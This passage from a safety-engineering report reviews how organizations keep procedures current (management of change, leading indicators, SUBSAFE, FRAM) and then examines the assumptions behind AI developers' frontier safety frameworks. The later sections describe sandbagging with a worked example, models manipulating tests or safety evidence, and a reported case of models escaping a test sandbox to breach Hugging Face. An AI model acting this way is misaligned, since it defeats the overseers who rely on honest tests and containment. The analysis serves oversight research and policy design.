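Delegation removes most of the steps in the lag, because the people close to the work see a change first and can act on it themselves. The usual example is the aircraft carrier, where the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. Researchers who studied carriers also reported that anyone who sees a problem is expected to take responsibility for it until it is solved or someone better placed takes over. Dulac and colleagues reply that this works because the parts of a carrier's operation are loosely connected, so one person's decision rarely upsets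 another's.

Leveson and colleagues note that the sailor's authority can only be used to move to a state that is safe whatever else is going on, and that there is little other traffic near a carrier. Busy airports, by contrast, have had several near misses between an aircraft abandoning its landing and another taking off from a crossing runway. Neither the pilot nor the controller had the airport-wide information needed to avoid them. Pilots still need the freedom to abandon a landing, so the fix has to come from whoever can change the take-off procedures or the runways.

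The Zeebrugge ferry disaster is a worse example of decisions that made sense separately. The *Herald of Free Enterprise* was away from its usual route, and the loading ramp could not reach the upper vehicle deck at high spring tides, so crews flooded the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. To keep to the schedule, the officer responsible for checking the doors went to the wheelhouse before the ship left, as officers commonly did. The ship's designers had left the car deck undivided so that vehicles could drive on and off easily, which also let water spread across it. The people who made these decisions did not know how their choices would combine, and 193 people died.

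The objection is a strong argument against letting local staff change how the work is done, but a weaker one against letting them stop it. Stopping causes problems of its own and is not always safe, as the airport example shows. Where it is safe, letting staff stop work protects them from an outdated rule without requiring them to understand the whole system.

An instruction to open one numbered valve before another goes out of date when someone replaces the pipes. A rule that states the constraint, such as requiring water to flow whenever catalyst is flowing, still applies. Fewer changes are relevant to a rule like this, so c is lower. Leveson recommends letting people choose how they meet a safety goal, but not whether they meet it.

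Such a rule is harder to follow. If the caretaker's card had said only that fumes must not build up in the hall, it would still have applied after the draughty windows were gone, but the caretaker would have needed a gas alarm to obey it. Managers, too, have to state what they value, check how particular decisions affect it and get feedback on the results. Leveson cites the losses of a Milstar satellite and two Mars probes, which accident reports blamed on a poor transition from direct supervision to this looser kind of control. The Milstar satellite was lost after a typing error in a data file for its rocket. Each group involved in testing thought another was testing with the real file.

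Slowing change lowers r and c directly, which gives the existing process time to keep up. Leveson and colleagues observed that American air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for thirty years, and that this stability had improved its accident record. The system had stayed the same because it could not introduce new technology safely, not because of a deliberate policy, and the result was near-gridlock in the skies. Aircraft carriers also changed slowly over about 75 years, with the arrival of jets the biggest upheaval, but a company that competes on new products can rarely wait that long. Slowing change also delays the changes that would make the work safer.

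A less restrictive version holds back only planned changes, each until its new rule is ready. New equipment may then sit idle for up to L months, but the company avoids decades of using old technology, and the rule is current on the day the equipment starts. This doesn't help with changes that can begin without anyone's permission, such as a town growing or a crew gradually finding a quicker way to do the job.

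## How organizations keep procedures current

In industry, management of change is a required safety review that holds back a planned change until the procedures for it are ready. It cannot catch unplanned changes, so organizations also use other methods, which start from different information and fail in different ways.

| Method | Starts from | Produces | How it often fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management of change | A proposed change | Approval, revised procedures and trained staff | People skip the review or treat the change as routine |
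| Recorded assumptions and leading indicators | The assumptions behind a rule | A warning that an assumption is weakening, with a planned response | Nobody has the job of checking or acting |
| Audits | The work, set against the rule or its assumptions | Findings for managers to correct | Staff behave differently for the auditors, or managers never follow up |
| Rule management | How people use the existing rules | Rules that managers keep, rewrite or scrap | Revision is slow, so people adapt the rules informally |
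| Models of the work | A procedure and an account of how people work | A list of mismatches | The account of the work is wrong |

### Reviewing planned changes

The US regulation that makes refineries certify their procedures every year also requires management of change. A plant covered by it must have a written process for changes to its chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures. The only exemption is a "replacement in kind", such as swapping a worn valve for an identical one. Before making a change, staff must set out:

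- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- what has to change in the operating procedures
- how long the change will last
- who has to authorize it

The company must also train the affected workers before the changed process starts up.

At Flixborough, a review of this kind would have started with the obvious difference between a reactor and a temporary pipe. Privatization at Walkerton might not have prompted a review, because it changed who tested the water but not the equipment, and the American list does not mention reorganizations. Leveson wants companies to review organizational changes too, including changes to the safety control structure.

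A review can still miss the problem. SOHO's operations team wrote a change request for A_CONFIG_N, but the people who knew what gyro A did in the safe mode never saw it. Reviewers have to find every rule that depends on what is changing. Leveson points out that the effort this takes depends largely on how well engineers documented the original hazard analysis.

Nobody seems to have a good figure for how often companies skip these reviews. Many accidents have followed unreviewed changes, and Leveson infers from this that non-enforcement is widespread, but she gives no rate. Accident reports are as poor a guide here as they are to deviations. If a plant reviewed 950 of its 1,000 changes in a year and all its accidents came from the other 50, the reports would cover only unreviewed changes, and it would look as if the plant never reviewed any. A company could get a better figure by picking a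 hundred completed maintenance jobs at random and checking how many of those that needed a review had one.

Leveson recommends making someone responsible for enforcing the reviews. Managers should reward people who put safety ahead of other goals and hold anyone who bypasses a review accountable, even if no accident follows.

### Writing down what a rule assumes

A reviewer can check a change against an assumption only if somebody has recorded it, which nobody had done for the caretaker's card.

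The designers of the TCAS collision warning system recorded the aircraft speeds and traffic density they assumed. They required the system to work with up to 24 aircraft within five nautical miles, and noted beside this requirement that traffic might reach that density by 1990 and would not exceed it for the next 20 years. Many of the system's calculations depend on that density. From the note, later engineers can see what to measure and roughly when traffic might exceed the assumed density.

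*A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) turns such records into a monitoring programme. A leading indicator is a warning sign that an assumption has failed or is weakening. Before choosing indicators, the organization decides how to protect each assumption. In the village hall, an air vent that nobody can close would keep the assumption about fumes true (a "shaping action"). A gas alarm would prepare for the assumption to fail (a "hedging action"). Replacing the windows would be a "signpost", a foreseeable event that should trigger a review. During operations, someone also has to check regularly whether the assumptions still hold.

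Every indicator needs a record of the assumption behind it, how and when someone will check it, and what they will do if the assumption no longer holds. Leveson's example is NASA, which set up an Independent Technical Authority after the loss of *Columbia* to control technical standards and approve exceptions.

Independent review depends on engineers bringing their decisions to the reviewers, and engineers could start working around it if reviews take too long. Someone is therefore assigned to track approval times as an indicator. If they rise significantly, managers find out why and change the programme to bring them back within acceptable limits. Managers can act before anyone has bypassed a review, whereas an audit would find the problem only afterwards.

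In this example, approval times would fall if reviewers began approving designs carelessly, and a manager watching only that number would mistake the fall for an improvement. Leveson lists careless approval as a separate risk, so it needs its own indicator, such as the proportion of requests that reviewers reject. Someone also has to decide in advance what counts as a significant rise.

Leveson chooses which assumptions to watch by asking whether each could plausibly fail during the system's life, rather than by estimating the probability. Such estimates have a poor record. Boeing assumed its 787 airliner would have one battery failure per 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000.

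Almost any assumption could fail, but Leveson argues that the list to check need not be endless. In her view, good design takes care of most assumptions, and people then need to check only that the design is working. An early version of the method, applied to NASA's new authority, produced a list of 250 risks, most of which needed no continuous assessment. The list is still long, though shorter than the Shuttle programme's 600 monthly measurements.

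Recording an assumption helps only if someone is responsible for checking it. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and the air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. The safety arrangements were based on the assumption that two controllers would be on duty and that airlines trained pilots to follow TCAS in a conflict. But the Swiss control centre had for some time left one controller alone at night, and the airline involved had long trained its pilots differently. Apparently nobody was responsible for checking the training, or whoever was responsible did not check it.

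When the Bhopal plant switched off the refrigeration that kept its chemical cool, staff raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound. A programme that checks only whether settings match current operations would have approved the new setting, even though the alarm no longer gave early warning of danger.

The evidence for assumption-based indicators is limited. Leveson found it practical to document the assumptions behind TCAS, but calls this experience anecdotal. Ioannis Dokas and colleagues tried a related method at a drinking water plant and identified 43 warning signs, 37 of which the plant was not already using. Experienced staff thought 14 important enough to add to their safety system, but the trial did not measure whether the water became safer.

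### Auditing the assumptions

A compliance audit of the Texas City start-up procedure would check whether managers had signed the annual certificate and whether operators had followed the steps. An audit that began with the procedure's assumptions would check whether the level gauge could show an overfilled tower and whether operators had any reason to overfill it. The second audit would have had a good chance of finding the problem, because the refinery's computers had records of earlier start-ups.

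Leveson wants every audit to begin with the safety constraints and the assumptions behind the design. Auditors should judge whether the constraints still hold, as well as list departures from the written procedures.

Even well-aimed audits can fail. Outside firms may soften their findings to keep a customer. Staff may tidy up before the auditors arrive and go back to their usual practices afterwards. Managers may ignore the results, as at Bhopal, where an audit two years before the gas leak found many of the deficiencies that later contributed to it. The company never made sure the plant corrected them.

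Leveson proposes a participatory audit. The people who control a process help write its rules, and some of them join the audit team, along with experts from other parts of the organization. The team discusses problems and possible solutions on the spot instead of sending a report weeks later. It also tests what staff know, which may differ from what the training manual suggests. Nobody uses the results to punish or rate individuals, and senior managers go through the same process.

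Staff are more likely to show auditors their real habits under these conditions, so work-as-disclosed becomes a better guide to work-as-done. But insiders may share the staff's blind spots. The instructors on the AWACS over Iraq knew the local practice of leaving helicopters with the wrong controller and saw nothing odd in it. Experts from other sites can help spot such practices, provided their own sites have not drifted in the same way.

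### Rewriting rules with the people who use them

In *Working to rule or working safely?*, Hale and Borys (2013) start from how people use existing rules and treat writing a new one as a later step. They try to combine two views of rules that resemble Dekker's Model 1 and Model 2.

Their framework is a cycle. Supervisors watch how people use a rule and find out why they depart from it. The organization then decides whether to enforce the rule, rewrite it or scrap it. If it needs rewriting, the people who will follow it help with the draft, and technical, safety and legal experts check it. Staff learn the new version, and supervisors watch how it is used. The framework emphasizes regular conversation between workers and their first-line supervisors, who can pass problems on to the experts.

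A Personnel Today article, *IOSH publishes guidance on creating health and safety rules* (2013), describes a nine-step guide for senior safety professionals based on work by Hale and Borys. They offered their framework for field testing, so it was not yet a proven method.

Procedures go out of date if reports from the work never lead to revisions. In the nine years before the Three Mile Island accident, the type of valve that stuck open there had stuck open eleven times at other plants. Engineers had also warned that operators were learning to do the wrong thing in some situations. The US nuclear regulator collected reports of irregular events but did not analyse them consistently, and nobody used the warnings to change operating practice. After the accident, the industry set up an institute to review plants and share lessons among them.

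According to Leveson, workers stop reporting when the forms are awkward, when nobody answers, or when they fear punishment. One large air traffic control project solved the problem of awkward forms by asking people only to copy the safety engineers on the e-mails they already sent about a fault.

Aviation has gone further by collecting flight data whether or not a pilot files a report. Airlines have used the data to change operating procedures for particular types of aircraft, and authorities have used them to change air traffic control at some airports. Voluntary reports remain useful but give a distorted count of problems. In a NASA study of nine years of helicopter reports, breaches of regulations were by far the largest category, perhaps because reporting a breach gives a pilot some protection from punishment.

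How quickly an organization can revise a rule affects whether people follow it. In the 1990s, the sociologist Mathilde Bourrier compared maintenance during planned shutdowns at nuclear plants in France and the United States. Workers at the American plants could quickly get an ill-fitting procedure changed on site, and they followed the written text closely. Workers at the French plants had no comparably quick way to change a procedure, so they worked around problems informally. The text stayed wrong, and the next crew had to solve the same problems again.

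Bourrier's comparison suggests that organizations can ask for strict compliance if they also make revision easy. It does not show that fast revision prevents accidents, because the study examined how people worked and the two countries differed in many other ways, including their regulators. But it is consistent with the calculation of revision lag, in which reviewing a rule more often achieves little if each revision takes months.

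### Comparing the text with the work

Dekker advises organizations to monitor the gap between procedures and practice. One method for this is Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), in which an analyst describes a job as a set of functions, such as "plan tomorrow's beds". For each function, the analyst asks what starts it, what it produces, what must already be in place, what resources it needs, what controls it and what time limits apply. Software draws the links between functions and marks any condition that the procedure leaves incomplete.

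Clay-Williams, Hounsgaard and Hollnagel (2015), in *Where the rubber meets the road*, applied FRAM to two draft guidelines for intensive care units. One, in Denmark, concerned moving patients from intensive care to a medical ward. Doctors and nurses from both units spent an hour and a half building a model with nine functions. The guideline was mainly meant to make patients and relatives feel secure about the move, but no function in the model served this purpose. Many of the other steps depended on a joint meeting that staff would have to call at short notice. The clinicians concluded that this was unrealistic and developed a different guideline together.

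The other draft, in Australia, used green, amber and red states to set out when an intensive care unit should accept or cancel planned surgery. A researcher first modelled the text and found 22 functions, several with results that no other function used. In the green state, for example, nobody was assigned to tell the surgeons that beds were available. After discussions with senior staff, the revised model had 20 functions, including those missing from the draft. It also showed that a daily planning meeting depended on so many busy people that the unit decided to plan another way.

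Both drafts had looked ready to use, so finding these faults beforehand was worth the few hours it took. However, Clay-Williams and colleagues report no results from after the guidelines came into use, so their claim that the method can reduce the need for workarounds is plausible but untested. The models were also based on documents and discussion, so they reflect what clinicians said about their work and would probably omit habits that everyone had stopped noticing.

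The Performance Analysis Technique begins with observing workers. Ashraf, Jei and colleagues, in *Performance Analysis Technique*, tested it on one task in a training simulator of an offshore oil platform. Workers follow a 16-step procedure to flush a column attached to a separation vessel so that they can verify its fluid levels. Four researchers studied video from cameras on the workers' hard hats and agreed on which steps the workers skipped, did out of order or did incorrectly. They then placed the steps in a hierarchy that links each one to the purpose of the task and to the goals of the whole system, such as safe operation.

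They found three deviations, though the task was completed each time without an incident:

- Two valves that isolate the column were closed in the reverse order. The column was still isolated, so the researchers judged the change acceptable and suggested that the procedure might allow either order.
- A valve that releases pressurized gas was opened quickly, although the procedure said to open it slowly. The researchers judged this unsafe because the gas could injure the worker or damage a relief valve. They recommended better training, clearer instructions or equipment that prevents fast opening.
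- Nobody was seen emptying the drained fluid into its tank. The researchers recorded the omission but did not work through its effect on the system's goals.

Unlike a count of deviations, the technique provides a reason for treating one deviation as harmless and another as dangerous. But that reason came from the analysts' knowledge of pressurized gas, which the hierarchy helped them organize. Analysts who did not know the hazard could draw the same diagram and approve the fast opening. One simulated task is also weak evidence of how well the technique would work for hundreds of procedures at a working plant, and Ashraf and colleagues call for tests on other tasks and in other industries.

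### SUBSAFE, the strict option

On 10 April 1963 the American nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people on board. Investigators concluded that a joint in a seawater pipe had failed and flooded the engine room. Moisture then froze in the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks, so the crew could not surface. During the last maintenance before the dive, a shipyard had used a new ultrasonic test to inspect 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 joints of this kind and found 14 per cent substandard. At that rate more than 400 joints were suspect, but the submarine went to sea. The investigators concluded that the Navy had not improved its management of risk as quickly as it had improved its submarines.

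The Navy created SUBSAFE 54 days after the loss of USS Thresher. It covers only the watertight hull and the systems that control flooding and bring the submarine back to the surface. Other programmes handle fire, weapons and the reactor. For everything SUBSAFE covers, the Navy requires evidence from observations, measurements or tests that someone else can verify. Work without this evidence does not count towards certification, even if it was done well.

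Certification continues throughout a submarine's life. Whenever maintenance disturbs a certified part, workers have to record what they did and show that they restored the part. Crews also carry out periodic inspections, and audit teams of 20 to 30 people, about four-fifths from other SUBSAFE facilities, check the records and the organizations. Managers responsible for cost and schedule can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved, and a third group checks both the managers and the technical authority.

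SUBSAFE strictly enforces its requirements but also revises them. Programme directors meet twice a year, and the meetings often lead to changes. Until 1986, auditors examined only individual submarines. Officials then decided that they had become complacent and began auditing every level of the organization, including headquarters, every two years.

The US Navy lost 15 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. By the time Leveson wrote, almost fifty years later, it had lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarine. Comparing with the long-run average overstates the improvement a little, because only three of the 15 losses came after the Second World War. But even at the postwar rate of one every six years, the Navy would have lost about eight more by 2010. Luck is an unlikely explanation, though submarine design and training also changed over the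 period, so SUBSAFE may not be responsible for all of the improvement.

SUBSAFE's requirements have been waived only once. In 1967 the head of the Navy allowed a shortened overhaul of the submarine *Scorpion* and postponed its SUBSAFE inspections, because Cold War demands left little time for maintenance. The programme's high standards had added to the pressure by making parts such as seawater piping scarce. *Scorpion* sank with its crew in May 1968. Leveson cites the loss as an argument against waivers, but also reports that the most likely cause was one of the submarine's own torpedoes exploding on board. SUBSAFE did not cover weapons, so full compliance might not have saved the crew.

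A collision in 2005 is better evidence that the programme works. The submarine *San Francisco* ran head-on into an underwater mountain, killing one crew member. The functions that SUBSAFE protects survived the impact. The hull did not flood, the emergency system for emptying the ballast tanks worked, and the submarine returned to port under its own power.

Leveson thinks commercial companies could adopt most of the programme. About 40,000 people work in it, many of them for private contractors. But the Navy has unusual advantages. It is the only customer and can refuse a late or badly documented submarine without losing business to a competitor. The main hazard, seawater entering the hull, stays the same from one design to the next. Building a submarine takes about five years, so collecting the evidence takes a small part of the submarine's life.

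Work that changes every few weeks has none of these advantages. Evidence about one version of a product may not apply to the next, which complicates change reviews at AI developers and other software companies. If certification takes longer than the time between versions, the company has to delay releases or use uncertified ones. The parts of SUBSAFE that would transfer most easily are its narrow scope, its demand for evidence that others can check, and its separation of safety approval from the people responsible for the schedule.

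### How strict to be

The case for strict control is strongest when a mistake could kill many people, the hazard is well understood and a few constraints can contain it. Leveson argues that if such a constraint makes the job impossible, managers should redesign the controls instead of granting a waiver. If no safe design exists, they should reconsider whether the system should operate at all, and the people who would suffer the losses should have a say.

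Even when a strict rule is right, slow approvals encourage people to go around the approvers, which is the failure NASA's indicator was meant to detect. Low-risk steps, such as the order for closing two isolation valves, probably do not justify the delay. If an organization reviews every small edit as thoroughly as a change to a critical valve, its reviewers will have too little time for the critical changes.

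Of these methods, only SUBSAFE has a long record of avoided accidents that can be compared with an earlier period. The Navy introduced its audits, certification, training and division of authority together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the improvement. For management of change, this report has many cautionary examples but no comparable before-and-after record. The support for leading indicators, FRAM and the Performance Analysis Technique comes from trials and demonstrations that did not track accident rates.

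In the Texas A&M survey, workers who rated their procedures more highly reported fewer incidents. This supports keeping procedures usable but does not show which method of doing so works best. A company with many similar plants could run a better test by introducing assumption-based audits at a randomly chosen half of them, then comparing how many outdated rules each group found and how long it took to correct them. Serious accidents would be too rare to compare the groups within a few years, but delays in correcting rules would be common enough.

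## What AI developers' safety procedures assume about their work

The companies that build the most capable AI models have written procedures for deciding when a model is safe enough to use. The top-level procedure is a safety framework, a published policy on which tests, safeguards and approvals the company's models need, and when. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed such policies in 2023. Twelve developers have since published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

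Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out in April 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but still used it that September in *Path to Astra* to classify the hacking ability of a new model, Astra.

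### Who decides, and on what information

The controllers are senior managers. At Anthropic, specialists draft a Risk Report, an account of how dangerous the company's models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is needed only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create.

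At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which top leadership accepts or rejects under the oversight of a board committee. Google DeepMind added a section on governance to its framework in April 2026, but the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found the section thin and the company still reliant on its own judgement, with little outside accountability. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme keeps safety approval away from the managers responsible for cost and schedule, whereas at Anthropic and OpenAI, executives who also answer for revenue make the final decision in ordinary cases.

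In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* organized the company's safeguards by the three stages of the controlled process. The first is research, including training, in which engineers develop the model. Much of this work is now reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The second is internal deployment, in which staff use the model, for example to write code. The third is public release. Executives can pause a training run, limit who uses a model or hold back a launch.

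They depend on several kinds of feedback:

- **Capability tests.** OpenAI runs automated tests with warning scores that it sets in advance. If the results are unclear, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack on the model by human experts.
- **Monitoring.** Software watches models while they work. OpenAI's newer system, which it described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), inspects a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.
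- **Reports.** Staff can report a suspected breach of the policy, and at Anthropic they can do so anonymously. The board receives a summary every quarter.

The frameworks are the upper layer of the control algorithm. The layers below are the instructions for running each test, the settings of the monitoring software and the lists of who may use which model. Anthropic also uses its Risk Reports as a kind of rule. When a report describes a safeguard, the company must either keep working that way or track the change and report it, usually in a later Risk Report. In resilience engineering terms, Anthropic has promised to disclose when work-as-done departs from the published description.

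OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies parts of the company's approach to legal requirements in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation (OpenAI, 2026), so anyone who revises it has to check whether the *Frontier Governance Framework* needs to change too.

### One rule from each framework

| Developer | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
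| Anthropic | The company determines that a model in internal use could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those of any model whose risks it has publicly analysed | It publishes an analysis of that model's risks within 30 days |
| OpenAI | A model reaches "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | The Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, and the leadership decides whether to deploy the model |
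| Google DeepMind | A model attains a Critical Capability Level, at which it could pose severe risks without further safeguards | The company carries out mitigation plans prepared in advance, and involves outsiders "where required or appropriate" |

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It rates a model "High" in biology if the model can give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon. If a model reaches the stricter "Critical" level, OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level, even if it never plans to release the model.

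OpenAI's rule can stop a launch. Anthropic's results in a publication, though the Responsible Scaling Officer separately approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models. Google DeepMind's commits the company to having a plan ready.

All three procedures leave a lot to judgement, using words such as "significantly", "sufficiently" and "appropriate". Anthropic did this deliberately, because it had found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid. Broad rules go out of date more slowly, but they give an auditor less to check. Anthropic acknowledges that two companies could have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

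An analyst can find the assumptions behind such rules by asking what must be true for following them exactly to prevent harm. Five stand out, though the companies have already qualified some of them.

### Risk rises at moments that someone can identify

The testing clause in OpenAI's framework works like a management-of-change rule. It requires an assessment of each new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) that the company plans to release. It also requires one for AI agents that are a substantial advance, even if only staff use them, and for significant changes to how an existing model is made available, such as letting customers train it further.

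American refineries may skip the review for a replacement in kind. Similarly, when OpenAI compresses or further trains a model it has already judged to be below High, the resulting model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think its capability has increased significantly.

The list of occasions for testing includes small updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability. But the company can learn that a gain is unexpectedly large only by measuring it, so an update that seems too minor to test might never trigger the rule. If the automated tests require few enough resources, running them on every update would close this gap.

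An unchanged model can also become more capable when someone writes better software around it, for example to let it use tools or plan a long task. OpenAI therefore treats any single test result as a lower bound on what the model could do, and promises to reassess "as needed", without a timetable.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report may describe the company as it was up to 30 days earlier. With six months between reports and the full 30-day lag, the published description is one month old when it appears and seven months old just before the next report. Its average age is four months, by the formula for regular reviews. With three months between reports, the average falls to two and a half months.

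Anthropic publishes separate analyses of its largest advances so that their risks are covered sooner. To decide when one is needed, the company compares a model with those whose risks it has already analysed in public, rather than with the previous release. Small unanalysed gains therefore add up until together they are significant enough to trigger an analysis. This is a good design, provided that someone is measuring the gains.

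### Tests can tell a safe model from an unsafe one

If a model scores below the warning levels on OpenAI's automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model needs no further action. This assumes that a low score means low capability, but OpenAI's framework describes the tests as proxies. They are a little like the light at Three Mile Island, which showed that a valve had received the command to close, not whether it had closed.

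An AI model can also distort its own test results by sandbagging, which means performing worse on a test than it would in real use. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and the warning level is 60. A model that could solve 80 recognizes the test and solves only 50. Everyone has followed the procedure, but the Safety Advisory Group sees a score below the warning level.

A controller who knew the true score would apply the rule correctly, so the immediate fault is in the process model. But if AI models in general become good at recognizing tests, a rule that treats a low score as reassuring is itself outdated. OpenAI's response to sandbagging, which depends on someone first suspecting it, is to find a way of testing that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability.

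According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI did not wait for a clear result on Astra but acted when it could no longer rule out Critical capability. Acting at that point protects against noisy tests, but a model that deliberately scored far below the threshold could still go undetected.

Anthropic no longer specifies in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, and says it can't guarantee its own standard against models that may learn to "detect and manipulate testing". It also recommends that, once AI systems do much of the analysis, developers examine whether those systems could have manipulated the evidence. An argument for safety can still hold if one test fails, but it has to include some evidence that a model cannot fake.

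### Harm begins with release

OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse of a model rated High in biology "before external deployment". This timing makes sense for misuse by novices outside the company, who can't use a model that only staff can reach. Security controls against theft apply earlier.

The same timing fits other threats less well. The High level for AI self-improvement covers models speeding up OpenAI's own research, which happens inside the company, yet the only safeguards listed for it are security controls. OpenAI treats that level as an early milestone by which it should have invested in stronger measures. The assumption holds for only part of the framework, however. For a High cybersecurity model, the framework also requires protection against misalignment in large-scale internal deployment, and at the Critical level, safeguards apply during development.

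The assessments described in OpenAI's legal document cover models that the company has released and, "in some cases", internal models that might get around human oversight.

Anthropic's policy lists misaligned AI inside AI companies as a near-term concern, because such a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The policy requires a public analysis of a significantly more capable model when it goes on sale. For internal use, however, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis, starting only when it determines that the model's risks are significantly higher. Staff could therefore use a model for a month or more before anyone outside the company learns about the risk.

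More information would not correct a safeguard that applies only at release, so the fault there is in the control algorithm.

OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. In September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI was still working on the framework that would codify this requirement.

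### The test environment contains the model

OpenAI tests a model at its strongest to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. Its framework calls for the highest settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request. Testing a weaker version would give false reassurance. However, testers must then work with the least restrained form of the model, which is safe only if it can't act outside the test environment.

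The usual protection is a sandbox, an isolated computer system where a program can run without affecting anything else. OpenAI recognized in 2025 that a model with strong hacking ability might bypass sandboxes and monitoring, which could undermine its efforts to manage every other risk. A hacking test is therefore safest when the model is bad at hacking. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that in 2026, during internal tests with reduced safeguards, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

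OpenAI has since required stronger isolation for high-risk work and says it now conducts frontier training without live internet access. In Leveson's terms, these are shaping actions, which keep the assumption true. Monitoring that can stop a run is a hedging action, in case the assumption fails. A high score on a hacking test could serve as the signpost for engineers to review the sandbox before testing the next model in it.

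### People do the work and review it at human speed

Under OpenAI's August 2026 monitoring rules, the system is meant to send an alert within 30 minutes of flagging something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they cannot. The two steps could take an hour. Since November, OpenAI has been able to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

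Most of the delay therefore comes before the order. Even an hour, which is quick for a safety committee, could be a very long time for a program that takes several actions a second. OpenAI's software stops the work automatically for one type of event, when a model in training reaches the internet. Automatic stops remove the human delay, but only for events that engineers have anticipated.

Reviews by committees and outsiders can take weeks. Anthropic sends a Risk Report to external reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and asks for comments within 30 days, so comments can arrive up to 37 days after the board receives the report. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement describes research so fast that a new generation of models takes about four weeks instead of twenty. At that speed, a successor could exist before the reviewers had commented on the original, and a six-month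 interval between reports would span six generations instead of one. OpenAI says its current oversight could not identify and mitigate new risks if research sped up that much.

Anthropic must have a Risk Report reviewed externally if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross that threshold is for AI progress to run at twice its previous rate, probably because AI is doing the research. Unless the Trust asks sooner, the requirement therefore begins when a month's delay matters most. The review can still improve later decisions, but it may come too late for the model it covers.

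Anthropic and OpenAI both plan to use AI to keep up with changes in their work. Anthropic intends to collect logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats and worrying behaviour, and OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon. This would shorten the delay, but the reviewers would be models too, and staff would have to trust the tests that showed those models to be reliable.

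### STAMP and STPA studies of AI developers

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) surveyed how developers look for hazards and found that their frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but described no systematic method. STPA, the hazard analysis method built on STAMP, would provide one. An analyst lists the losses to avoid, maps the controllers, and asks how each control action could become unsafe.

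Earlier publications mostly argued for using STPA on AI or tried it on narrow systems. Mylius cites two that make the general case, one that works through case studies and a 2025 one by Ayvali that applies the method to the wider process of AI development. Google has also tried using STPA to make its services more reliable. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and fixing them would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

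Mylius goes further by applying all four steps to one use of a model inside an AI company. The system under study is the company itself, so the map includes teams of people as well as software. Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss. Showing that they do miss them would require two teams to analyse the same system, one with each method. The analysis leaves out everything that happens before deployment.

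None of these studies, as Mylius describes them, examines whether a particular developer's written rules still fit its work. Ayvali's comes closest, but it concerns the development process in general. The method itself would suit the task. Take the decision to approve a release, and put STPA's four questions to it:

- Could harm follow if the leadership withholds approval, for instance from a version that fixes a security flaw?
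- Could harm follow if it approves, for instance because a test understated the model's ability?
- Could the approval come at the wrong time, before testers have seen the final version?
- Could it last too long, after a new feature has changed what the model can do?

OpenAI's testing clause addresses the fourth question because it calls for a new assessment for a significant new feature. To answer the others, an analyst would need to know how the company makes decisions day to day.

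### What outsiders cannot see

AI developers mostly don't publish their instructions for running tests, the settings that trigger monitoring alarms or the records of committee discussions. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. This thoroughly compares what companies have promised, but it can't show what they do. A company might have excellent internal procedures despite a vague framework, or ignore a detailed one.

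Outsiders could not have learned from the Preparedness Framework, for example, that OpenAI was not monitoring some of the training runs in which models used tools. OpenAI disclosed this in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach.

Anthropic gives the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees and must disclose each redaction in the public version. It also commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. Under the policy, this review covers whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether the results were good, so it would probably not flag an outdated rule that everyone had followed.

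## Cases in which AI training and deployment moved ahead of the rules

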